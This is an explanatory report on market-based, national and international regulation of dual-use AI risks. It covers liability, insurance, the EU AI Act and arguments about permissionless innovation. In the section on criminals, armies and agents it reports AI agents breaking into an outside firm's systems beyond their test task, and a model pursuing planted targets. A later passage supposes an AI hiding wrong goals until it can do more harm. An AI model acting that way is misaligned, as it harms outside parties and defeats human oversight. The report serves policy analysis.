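# Market-based and international regulation of dual-use AI risks

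## What dual-use AI risks are and who can regulate them

A technology is dual-use when people can use it for both peaceful and harmful purposes, particularly military ones. Nuclear fuel and pesticide chemistry are older examples. Artificial intelligence (AI) is also dual-use because its leading systems are general-purpose. A model that helps a programmer find flaws in her own software can also help a thief find flaws in someone else's, and a model that explains laboratory technique to a student can explain it to anyone. People disagree about who should limit the harmful uses. Some would leave most of the work to owners, courts, insurers and competing developers, others think rules shared between countries are necessary, and there are many positions in between.

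The term "dual-use" dates from the 1990s, when the US Office of Technology Assessment applied it to technologies that underlie weapons of mass destruction and also have civilian purposes. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes two meanings that have developed since. Specialists in arms control and export control usually mean technology with both civilian and military uses. In debates about technology and society, the term often covers anything with a good main purpose and a harmful secondary one that its makers did not intend, which includes uses in cybercrime and political manipulation. The wider meaning is more useful for AI because it covers misuse by non-military groups such as ransomware gangs.

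The choice of meaning has legal consequences. CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from around 2024, takes the narrow meaning from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control understanding among 42 countries. The arrangement covers some software but exempts whatever is "generally available to the public". An open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone with the hardware can run or alter it, would seem to be exempt. The European Union's AI Act does not use the term dual-use for AI models.

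### Criminals, armies and agents

Misuse by private persons is the most familiar risk. Boulanin and colleagues cite a case reported in August 2025 by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, in which criminals used its coding tool to run parts of a data-theft and extortion campaign. The tool selected which data to steal and set the ransoms. Many ordinary products can also be used for violence, and Boulanin and colleagues give the example of the Toyota pick-up trucks that the terrorist organisation ISIS favoured. They think AI is different because it lowers the skill an attacker needs, lets a few people operate at a much larger scale, and may open up new ways of doing harm.

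Use by armed forces differs because it need not break any law, and the user may be the government that writes the rules. The drone maker DJI publicly opposes the weaponisation of its products, but fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine. AI can also advise commanders. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, warns that officers under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make. He also admits that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or widen a war. According to the US Treasury Secretary, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes this.

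AI can also cause harm that no person intends. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, and it can exceed its instructions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of how it prepared its GPT-6 Astra model for release, distinguishes this risk from misuse and adds that it exists inside the company before customers have access to the model. OpenAI had seen this earlier in the year, when its agents broke into the systems of an outside firm, Hugging Face, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. It later built a simulated version of the test with tempting targets planted around the assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went for those targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra in none. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the developer and from a test modelled on a failure it already knew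 about.

The distinction between the three risks matters for regulation because one rule may not address them all. A licensing rule that vets customers may stop a criminal, but it does nothing to stop an agent that acts in unintended ways when a harmless customer uses it. A government is also unlikely to refuse a licence to its own army.

### One measurement for cyberattack and one for biology

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra was a frontier model, that is, one of the most capable in existence at the time. Under the company's own safety rules, which it calls its Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

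- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

In expert-led trials, Astra built a chain of attacks that began when a browser opened a web file, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer. When tested on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs code inside the Chrome browser, it found and exploited two more that nobody had reported. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers. It repeated the designation in its *Safety overview* (2026).

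The designation has limits as evidence, because OpenAI assessed its own model against its own threshold and the scores reflect a level of access that ordinary users do not get. However, the designation also brought delay and extra safeguards, so the company had some reason to avoid it. It measures what the model can do, not how often people will succeed in using it to do harm. The refusal rate is more relevant to that question. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, leaving about one in twelve for the company's other filters to catch.

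The results in biology are much less dramatic. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together model viral reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants received no protocol to follow and no training except in safety.

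The preregistered main endpoint was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without them (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759).

This does not show that the models made no difference. The whole trial had only nine completions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Most of the secondary results favour the models. People who had them did better at cell culture (68.8 against 55.3 per cent, P = 0.059) and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as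 likely. The 95 per cent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are also consistent with no benefit or a small handicap. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is good evidence about novices working alone with mid-2025 models, but weak evidence about trained biologists or models released a year later. It also can't be compared directly with the Astra designation, because OpenAI tested what a model can do by itself in a field where the entire attack is software, while Hong and colleagues tested what physical tasks people can do with a model's advice.

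### Who could make the rules

The argument over regulation uses a few concepts that are easier to understand through examples outside AI. A property right is legally protected control over a thing, including the power to keep others out. A householder, for example, may choose whom to let into her home. Liability is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, as when a shop leaves its floor wet and has to compensate a customer who slips. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision or transaction that causes it, such as the sleep neighbours lose when someone holds a party until four in the morning. Liability is one way to make the person who decided bear such a cost.

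A public good is a benefit that nobody can be excluded from and that one person's use does not diminish. Street lighting is the usual example. Passers-by get the light whether or not they pay, so each household is tempted to let the others pay for it. Protection against an epidemic works in much the same way. A treaty is an agreement between states that binds only those that join it. Under postal treaties, for example, a post office delivers letters that carry another country's stamps.

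From these materials societies have built quite a range of arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | What a rule-breaker faces | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and contracts | The parties, with judges to settle disputes | Damages, or loss of the service | A developer cuts off a customer who breaches its terms of use |
| Industry standards | Companies, auditors, insurers | Loss of a certificate, of cover or of reputation | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
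| National or EU law | Legislatures and agencies | Fines, exclusion from the market, prosecution | The EU AI Act |
| Treaty without inspection | States | Complaints and pressure from other states | The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 |
| Treaty with inspection | States, with an international body to check on them | An adverse finding, then pressure or sanctions | The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 |

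The last two rows differ in verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The rows can overlap. For example, insurers can require clients to meet an industry standard, and members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists together but enforce them through their own export laws.

Governments can also regulate AI through domestic law, so someone who rejects an international treaty need not rely on markets alone. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, opposes an international regime. He thinks it would restrain open societies and leave secretive ones free, because outsiders cannot tell the training of a dangerous model from ordinary computing. Yet he accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI in hiring, lending, medicine and policing, and he wants transparency and accountability from whoever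 leads the field. He claims that domestic oversight can hold companies to account within a country's borders but cannot control what the rest of the world builds. Boulanin and colleagues regard self-governance by the AI community as insufficient and call for both domestic government intervention and international coordination.

How far domestic law reaches also depends on the risk. Under its own laws, a country can punish criminals at home and hold developers responsible for their agents. Its legislature can restrain its own armed forces if it has the will, but it has no authority over anyone else's. Domestic law does reach slightly further across borders than Koonin suggests, because a country or bloc with a large market can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU does.

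### The law in late 2026

In early December 2026 the EU had the most developed binding rules for AI developers. Providers of general-purpose models have had documentation duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment will not apply until December 2027 or later (Legal 500, 2026, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and in November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more about their safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act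 Newsletter #115*). A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images followed on 2 December (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). In the United States, the AI-specific duties on developers come from the states, including California. Koonin counts New York's RAISE Act as already in effect, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives 1 January 2027. Congress has passed no comprehensive law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*), and November's midterm elections have not yet changed that. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports and independent audits, is still a bill, and one of its two authors is rewriting it (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Federal measures aimed at developers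 are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to share models with government evaluators, and the White House accord of September sets no duty to report to regulators (Lee and Hedlin, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*). No global treaty governs dual-use AI. The EU was still pressing for a worldwide pact in late November, and the United States and China have agreed to a dialogue, as reported in September (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law does exist, which the EU ratified in May (Council of Europe, 2026) and Canada and Japan have signed (Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

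## The case for property rights and decentralised innovation

Many supporters of free markets do not see the lack of a global AI treaty as a problem. They expect owners, customers, courts and competing developers to deal with most of the harm AI may do, and a worldwide regulator to do worse. They favour permissionless innovation, under which anyone may build and sell new technology without prior approval and the law deals with harms afterwards. They oppose the precautionary principle, under which a developer must show that a product is safe before releasing it.

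Their case has four premises:

1. The knowledge needed to manage AI's risks lies scattered among millions of people, and no central body can collect it.
2. People learn to use a technology safely by trying it, so a rule of prior approval blocks the discovery of remedies as well as harms.
3. States make and use most of the world's weapons, and states would also write and enforce any international rules.
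4. A body powerful enough to control AI everywhere would itself be a danger, and nobody could easily remove it.

Someone who accepts all four can still believe that AI is dangerous. The conclusion is only that private decisions under ordinary law will manage the danger better than a global authority would.

### What a regulator cannot know

The first premise comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that the price system lets a society use facts that no single person knows in full. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and people who use tin economise, although hardly any of them know what happened. Canners who can switch to glass do so, and the rest pay more. A planner who wanted the same result would need to know every canner's circumstances, including things the canners had never written down.

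The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies this to AI, arguing that no federal agency can match the combined knowledge of millions of users and developers. A hospital technician, for example, knows which scanners run on software that nobody can update, while an official in Washington or Geneva does not. Property rights let people act on such knowledge without asking permission. The hospital can disconnect its own scanners, a cloud company can turn away a suspicious customer, and a developer can keep its model's parameters private.

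The article also claims that AI's errors become visible instantly, so companies must fix them or lose their customers. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but much less so for ransomware, because the victim never bought the model and the attacker, who is the customer, has no reason to leave. The price of tin works as a signal because everyone who wants tin has to pay it. Developers face no comparable price for what a hospital stands to lose, though liability and insurance are attempts to create one. Hayek therefore gives a good reason to doubt that a central regulator would know enough, but a weaker reason to think that markets will do better with harm to outsiders.

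### Trial and error

Adam Thierer, of the US think tank the R Street Institute, is the best-known defender of permissionless innovation for AI. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that requiring prior approval causes losses that are easy to miss, such as products that never appear and lessons that nobody learns. He cites the claim that regulation cut learning short in nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aviation. He also thinks that more technology is often the remedy for a technological risk.

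Writers in this camp also point to past warnings about AI that did not come true. OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model in 2019 for fear of fake news and spam, and The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) notes that civilisation survived. McGarry (2026), in *AI Geniuses Are Decidedly Not Policy And Economic Geniuses*, recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that human radiologists would disappear, yet hospitals now employ record numbers of them. These cases are a fair reason to ask for evidence behind the next warning, but they are very weak evidence about whether it is right, because GPT-6 Astra has built a working attack on a web browser and GPT-2 could not break into anything.

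### The state as the danger

*The Threats of AI Come from the State*, an essay in Mises Wire, published by an American libertarian institute, focuses on the third premise. It argues that scientists worry about AI reaching "bad actors" but overlook the one with the worst record, the state. US government agencies funded early research on neural networks, and Anthropic has worked with the data company Palantir to offer its models to intelligence and defence agencies.

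This historical claim is hard to dispute, since states hold the nuclear arsenals and ran the large chemical and biological weapons programmes. But it supports the case for markets less than the essay suggests, because a government that wants a military model can buy or commission one. Armies could also use the open, decentralised and encrypted AI that the essay favours, since it would be open to the public.

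Some evidence for the fourth premise emerged in 2026, although it came from a national government, not a global one. In April Anthropic announced a model called Mythos, which it considered too good at hacking for general release. The White House then asked the company not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The voluntary government reviews under the executive order of 2 June were to take 30 days, but the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify might stay classified. On 12 June the Commerce Department shut off worldwide access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Two weeks later the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing regime whose requirements nobody knew, including the administration.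 AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* warned that the freedom to release a model now depended on standards "devised in secret".

This is good evidence that officials will use discretionary power over AI once they have a reason to. It is weaker evidence against written rules, because the government acted with no treaty in force and no comprehensive law from Congress. The state also did not end up with a monopoly, since OpenAI was able to release Astra to the public in September.

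A related worry is that regulation would concentrate power in companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for rules that slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that such rules would protect Anthropic, because only large, established firms could afford to comply. This risk is serious if the rules apply to everybody. A rule that applied only to the most expensive models would burden small companies much less, but it could still discourage them from catching up with the leaders.

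### How much law each writer accepts

Almost all of these writers accept some regulation. In his 2023 study, Thierer dismisses a global regulatory authority as unwise and unworkable, and calls bans and pauses futile because rival states will not agree to them. But he accepts some treaties, sanctions and narrowly targeted export controls. He also wants more soft law, meaning informal norms, standards and codes of conduct that courts cannot enforce. He allows precaution where a harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks lethal autonomous weapons may require it.

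In his study, he also expects some states to act alone or in pairs if broad agreements fail. His example is Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and was probably the work of the United States and Israel. He worries that such sabotage could escalate into wider conflict. So even on his account, doing without effective international rules has security risks of its own.

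Thierer's later work takes the same position. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), he asked Congress for a national policy framework for AI, partly because he feared that American policy was becoming more like Europe's. In September 2026 he and Nicholas Thielman attacked a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Their article, the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), treats the bill as an attempt to put technology and speech under government control.

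Others in the camp also accept some regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) supports light-touch regulation of "core concerns". The Daily Economy accepts regulation of AI that someone is demonstrably using as a weapon of war or has modified for crime. That exception covers much of the dual-use problem, but "demonstrably" requires proof of use, so the rule would apply only after an attack.

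Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, states his exception most carefully. In Hyperdimensional's *Before Leviathan Wakes* (2026) he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including pauses, bans and rules on algorithmic discrimination. He does want the state to help manage catastrophic risks, by which he means extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced model. He excludes the idea that AI itself might turn on humanity, of which he is sceptical. He has four reasons for the exception:

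- Mass death and destruction are very bad.
- National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state at all.
- Companies have too little incentive to prevent harms larger than they could ever pay for. If a hacker used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, a lawsuit could take no more than the company was worth, which he puts at $800 billion.
- The national security agencies will get involved anyway, so people who distrust the state should define its role before it takes everything.

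The fourth reason turns the concentration-of-power argument into a case for limited regulation, and the events of June 2026 fit it well. Ball would place private institutions between the government and the developers so that neither has full control. Opponents of the market-only view also make an objection close to his third reason. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock name Thierer as a defender of that view and reply that risks to national security are the kind of externality that markets handle poorly.

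Scholars of emergent order reach a similar position from within Hayek's tradition. An emergent order is a pattern that nobody designed and that arises from many people's separate actions, as a language does. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025), in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*, think generative AI has mostly developed in this way, to good effect. They add that emergent orders can also be "perverse", as with conspiracy networks and violent militias, which AI helps by making persuasive material easier to produce. This is an important concession for anyone who relies on Hayek, because it means that the lack of a central planner does not guarantee a good outcome. They recommend soft law and private governance within a federal structure, which allows different rules in different places.

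### Hanson's reply to the vulnerable world

The best-known argument for giving a global authority strong powers is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He argues that if such a technology exists and people keep inventing, civilisation will probably be devastated unless it gets much better at policing individuals and at governing itself globally. He considers measures such as restricting dangerous information and materials, and surveillance good enough to stop an attack while it is being prepared.

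The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post, when the paper was still a draft. Thierer cites him among scholars who think Bostrom gave too little weight to the downsides of such controls. Thierer adds that nobody could persuade every government to accept a system that watched all of its scientists, and that such a system would discourage protective research as well as dangerous research.

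Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a black ball, and that worldwide surveillance would prevent half of such disasters. Surveillance then removes 2.5 percentage points of risk. If it also has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of leading to permanent tyranny, and we count that as equally bad, we are better off without it. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the hypothesis alone cannot justify the surveillance. But this objection weakens as the proposed rules become narrower. It is a poor argument against inspectors who visit declared data centres, because they have far less power to abuse than a body that monitors everyone's computer.

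### Can defenders get there first?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, proposed a decentralised alternative in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). He called it d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" for several words, chiefly "defensive" and "decentralised". It aims to speed up technologies that make protection easier relative to attack, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software. Bostrom had earlier proposed a similar idea, differential technological development. Buterin's version relies more on many separate builders and funders, and less on any authority that decides what is dangerous. But in a January 2025 follow-up he also supported liability rules and, if those proved too weak, a mechanism that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

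Whether d/acc can work depends on timing. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can search the same code for the same flaws. For any one flaw, the defenders win if

*time to find it + time to fix it + time to install the fix < defenders' head start + time attackers need to find and exploit it.*

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster, and it can help write the fix, but it does much less to get the fix installed. Chrome normally updates itself, so a flaw like the one Astra found in its V8 engine can disappear from most computers within days or weeks of a fix. A hospital that updates its equipment twice a year stays exposed for months. It may even be worse off than if nobody had looked for the flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what was fixed.

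Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Mythos. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how Project Glasswing let selected companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems while the public had no access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme also gives defenders earlier or wider access to its models' cyber abilities. These schemes are some of the best evidence for the market position. No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos back. It owned the model and chose its customers, which is how property rights are supposed to manage risk.

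One owner's restraint gives defenders a head start only until another owner releases a similar model. On 13 June, about two months after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese company Zhipu released an open-weight model called GLM 5.2. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* puts it within one percentage point of the leading American models, at about a fifth of the cost, though this does not establish that it matched Mythos at hacking. Zhipu had the same right over its model as Anthropic had over Mythos, and used it to publish. Property rights offer no way to settle a disagreement between owners about whether to release such models.

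Waiting also costs developers money. According to a passage Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months of wide release, before competitors catch up. A company that gives defenders three months of exclusive access to its model loses much of that period. We should therefore expect voluntary head starts to be fairly short, and shorter when competition is fierce.

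Timing is worse for defenders in biology than in software, because a new vaccine takes months to develop and produce while a contagious virus spreads. Air filtration is more promising because it works against many airborne germs, including unknown ones, but people have to install it before an outbreak.

### Has AI overtaken Hayek?

The economist Daron Acemoglu suggested in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate, 2023) that even if Hayek was right about decentralisation, AI may have fundamentally changed the situation. In its simplest form, the worry is that a planner no longer needs millions of people to act on their own knowledge, because a machine could collect and process it all.

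A follower of Hayek can answer that the main obstacle is missing information, not computing power. A machine can't process facts that nobody has recorded, and people often don't know what they would give up until they have to choose. They also have reasons to mislead an official who asks. A hospital technician, for example, may not want to report that the scanners are insecure.

This reply works well for the economy as a whole, but less well for frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and they learn what those models can do by testing them. OpenAI, for example, knew about Astra's hacking ability before its customers did. A regulator who wants to know how dangerous a model is needs to question only a handful of companies, not millions of people. Hayek's argument remains strong for protecting potential victims, since knowledge of who is vulnerable and what protection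 would cost them is scattered.

### Errors that nobody can undo

Bostrom argues that we cannot rely on trial and error for risks that threaten humanity's existence, because we would not get a second trial. Some ordinary decisions about AI are also irreversible, on a smaller scale. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that policymakers may have no way to fix a mistake once a developer has released an open model or chips have left the country. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot but cannot recall copies of a model from other people's computers.

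Defenders of permissionless innovation reply that most errors are recoverable and that we learn from them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm, but OpenAI used the incident to design a better test. Defenders also argue that caution can cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies before a delayed treatment arrives, and that fear of one irreversible error can lead officials to treat every product as if it carried the same risk. After Mythos, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must. Lawfare counts proposals of this kind as overreach.

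These replies are good arguments against requiring prior approval for AI in general. They do not address the strongest case for the objection, the open release of a model that could help someone kill many people. Thierer's exception for irreversible and catastrophic harm seems to cover that case. If it does, somebody has to test such a model before its developer publishes it, and somebody must have the power to stop the release, which amounts to prior approval for a small class of models. Thierer's presumption in favour of freedom can still apply to other models. The hard question is who decides which models need approval when their developers work in different countries.

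## How liability, insurance and private certification would price the risk

Supporters of markets would make developers pay for the harm their models do, without giving anybody the power to approve models. A developer that expected to pay would have its own reasons to test a dangerous model before publishing it, and to hold it back if the tests went badly. Liability damages and insurance premiums would supply the price that Hayek's argument depends on, and certification would reward careful developers.

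### A bargain between neighbours

The economist Ronald Coase explained in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) how private parties might settle such costs between themselves. Their legal rights would determine who pays, but they would reach the cheaper solution whichever of them had the right. In one of his cases, a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the noise costs the doctor $300 a month in lost work, and a quieter machine would cost the confectioner $200 a month. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner will buy the quieter machine. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor will pay him between $200 and $300 a month to buy it. If the quieter machine cost $400 a month, the noise would continue in both cases, but the confectioner would have to compensate the doctor if the doctor had a right to quiet.

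This works only if the right is clear, bargaining is cheap and the parties can identify each other. Coase did not think real life usually meets these conditions, and much of his article is about what courts should do when it doesn't.

AI misuse falls far short of all three conditions for bargaining. Before a developer releases a model that can break into hospital software, the future victims don't know they will be harmed. There may be millions of them in dozens of countries, and each would be tempted to let the others pay for safety. The law is often unclear about what a developer owes to strangers. The attacker takes no part in the bargain and wouldn't keep to it anyway. Bargaining works much better between a developer and its business customers, who can write security duties into their contracts.

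### Negligence and strict liability

When people cannot bargain beforehand, tort law lets the injured party sue afterwards. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, has the best-developed proposals in this field and discusses them at length in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

The two main liability rules are negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, the victim must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes use a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply this rule to blasting with explosives.

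Suppose that releasing a model carries a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion. A $100 million precaution would halve the risk, preventing $500 million of expected harm. A court that could work out these figures would find a firm negligent for omitting the precaution. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes it owes nothing if the disaster happens anyway, so the remaining $500 million of expected harm falls on other people. Such a firm would go ahead with a release worth only $200 million to it. Under strict liability, it would also have to count the $500 million, and would cancel the release.

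Weil prefers strict liability for this kind of risk. Other scholars expect less from tort law in general. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* analyses the choice between negligence and its alternatives. In an article with Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung, he gave tort law a subsidiary role, filling gaps until regulators take over. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) replied that liability deserves the main role because it directly addresses the core problem, that developers put outsiders at risk.

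### A firm that cannot pay

So far the example has assumed that the firm can pay $1 trillion. Now suppose it has $10 billion in assets. A court can't take more than the firm has, so

*expected liability = chance of the disaster × the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller.*

The firm's expected liability is 0.1 per cent of $10 billion, or $10 million, although the expected harm is still $1 billion. The $100 million precaution now saves the firm only $5 million and everyone else about $500 million, so the firm declines it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Strict liability doesn't help, because a bankrupt firm pays the same as it would under negligence.

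A firm's incentive to take the precaution depends on its size. The precaution would pay for itself if the firm had $200 billion to lose. Ball's figure for Anthropic was $800 billion, and shareholders who could lose that much would buy the precaution even if victims could never turn the shares into cash. The example therefore describes a small developer better than a giant one. But some harms would far exceed what even a giant firm has to lose. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. If a release carried a 0.1 per cent chance of harm on that scale, halving the risk would be worth $8 billion to the public but only $400 million to an $800 billion company.

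Trout adds reasons why even a solvent developer may take too little care. The companies are racing, and the winner may take most of the market. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while competitors get much of the benefit. He also expects that one bad accident would turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island turned it against nuclear power, and each company would prefer that the others pay to prevent such an accident.

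### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil says he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes, and accepts that nobody could compensate the victims of one. He would instead make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in cases where they can afford them. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes such a case, in which an AI system reveals that it is pursuing the wrong goals while the damage is still limited and its operators can reprogram it or shut it down. A more calculating system might have behaved well until it could do much more harm. Ordinary damages would compensate only the people the system hurt, so Weil would also charge the developer for the catastrophe it risked.

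In the example, punitive damages would have to recover the $990 million gap between expected harm and expected liability. The award for each near miss is therefore $990 million divided by the chance that one happens. If the release has a 20 per cent chance of causing an incident that the firm can pay for, the award is $4.95 billion, about half of the firm's $10 billion in assets. If the chance is 1 per cent, the award is $99 billion. The precaution is then worth almost nothing to the firm, because it would only reduce the award to $49.5 billion, which the firm still could not pay. With these assets, the scheme can recover the full amount only if the chance of a near miss is at least 9.9 per cent.

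Weil concedes that liability can deter large incidents only when smaller, more likely ones accompany them, and he is not sure that any politically viable policy would do much about other large incidents. This is a serious gap for dual-use AI because, while hacking tools probably produce many small incidents before a large one, a group that uses a model to design a pathogen may give no warning.

Companies might also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the firm could spend $50 million on such measures and cut the chance of a near miss from 20 to 10 per cent. If the award stayed at $4.95 billion, this would reduce its expected damages by $495 million. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this could happen, and says the formula for damages should therefore give heavy weight to how closely the risk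 of the small harm tracks the risk of the large one. This would be hard for a jury, which would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never took place.

American law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million of injury, Weil's award in the example would be 495 times the ordinary damages.

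### What insurers can carry

Weil would also make developers buy liability insurance, with requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as he explained in a talk listed in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. In theory, this solves the whole problem, because an insurer that covered the full $1 trillion would charge at least $1 billion for the release, but about $500 million less if the firm took the precaution, so the firm would take it.

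However, no insurer can pay $1 trillion. Suppose the firm could buy $50 billion of cover on top of its own assets. Halving the risk would then save the firm and its insurer a total of $30 million, still much less than the precaution's $100 million cost. The cover would have to reach $190 billion before the precaution paid for itself. By comparison, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion. Trout recalls that insurers quickly limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it, until the US government stepped in.

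The insurance market that Trout described in January 2026 offered nowhere near such sums. Some major insurers had begun to exclude AI from their policies. Other policies don't mention AI, so the insurers may be carrying a risk they have never priced. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover for multibillion-dollar lawsuits, even over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts fear. If the law simply ordered developers to insure, the largest might set up "captives", subsidiaries that insure their own parent companies. A captive adds little outside money and is a poor check on the company that owns it.

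Trout is still fairly hopeful, because insurers can do more than set prices. They can inspect their clients, require safeguards and pay for research that no single client would fund. In the 1970s American nuclear insurers had very little data, but they expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of running a reactor, which was the right order of magnitude. A government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout thinks AI should be easier to assess, since an insurer can cheaply attack a live model to find its weaknesses, but not a live reactor. He would like developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, so that each would have a reason to watch the others.

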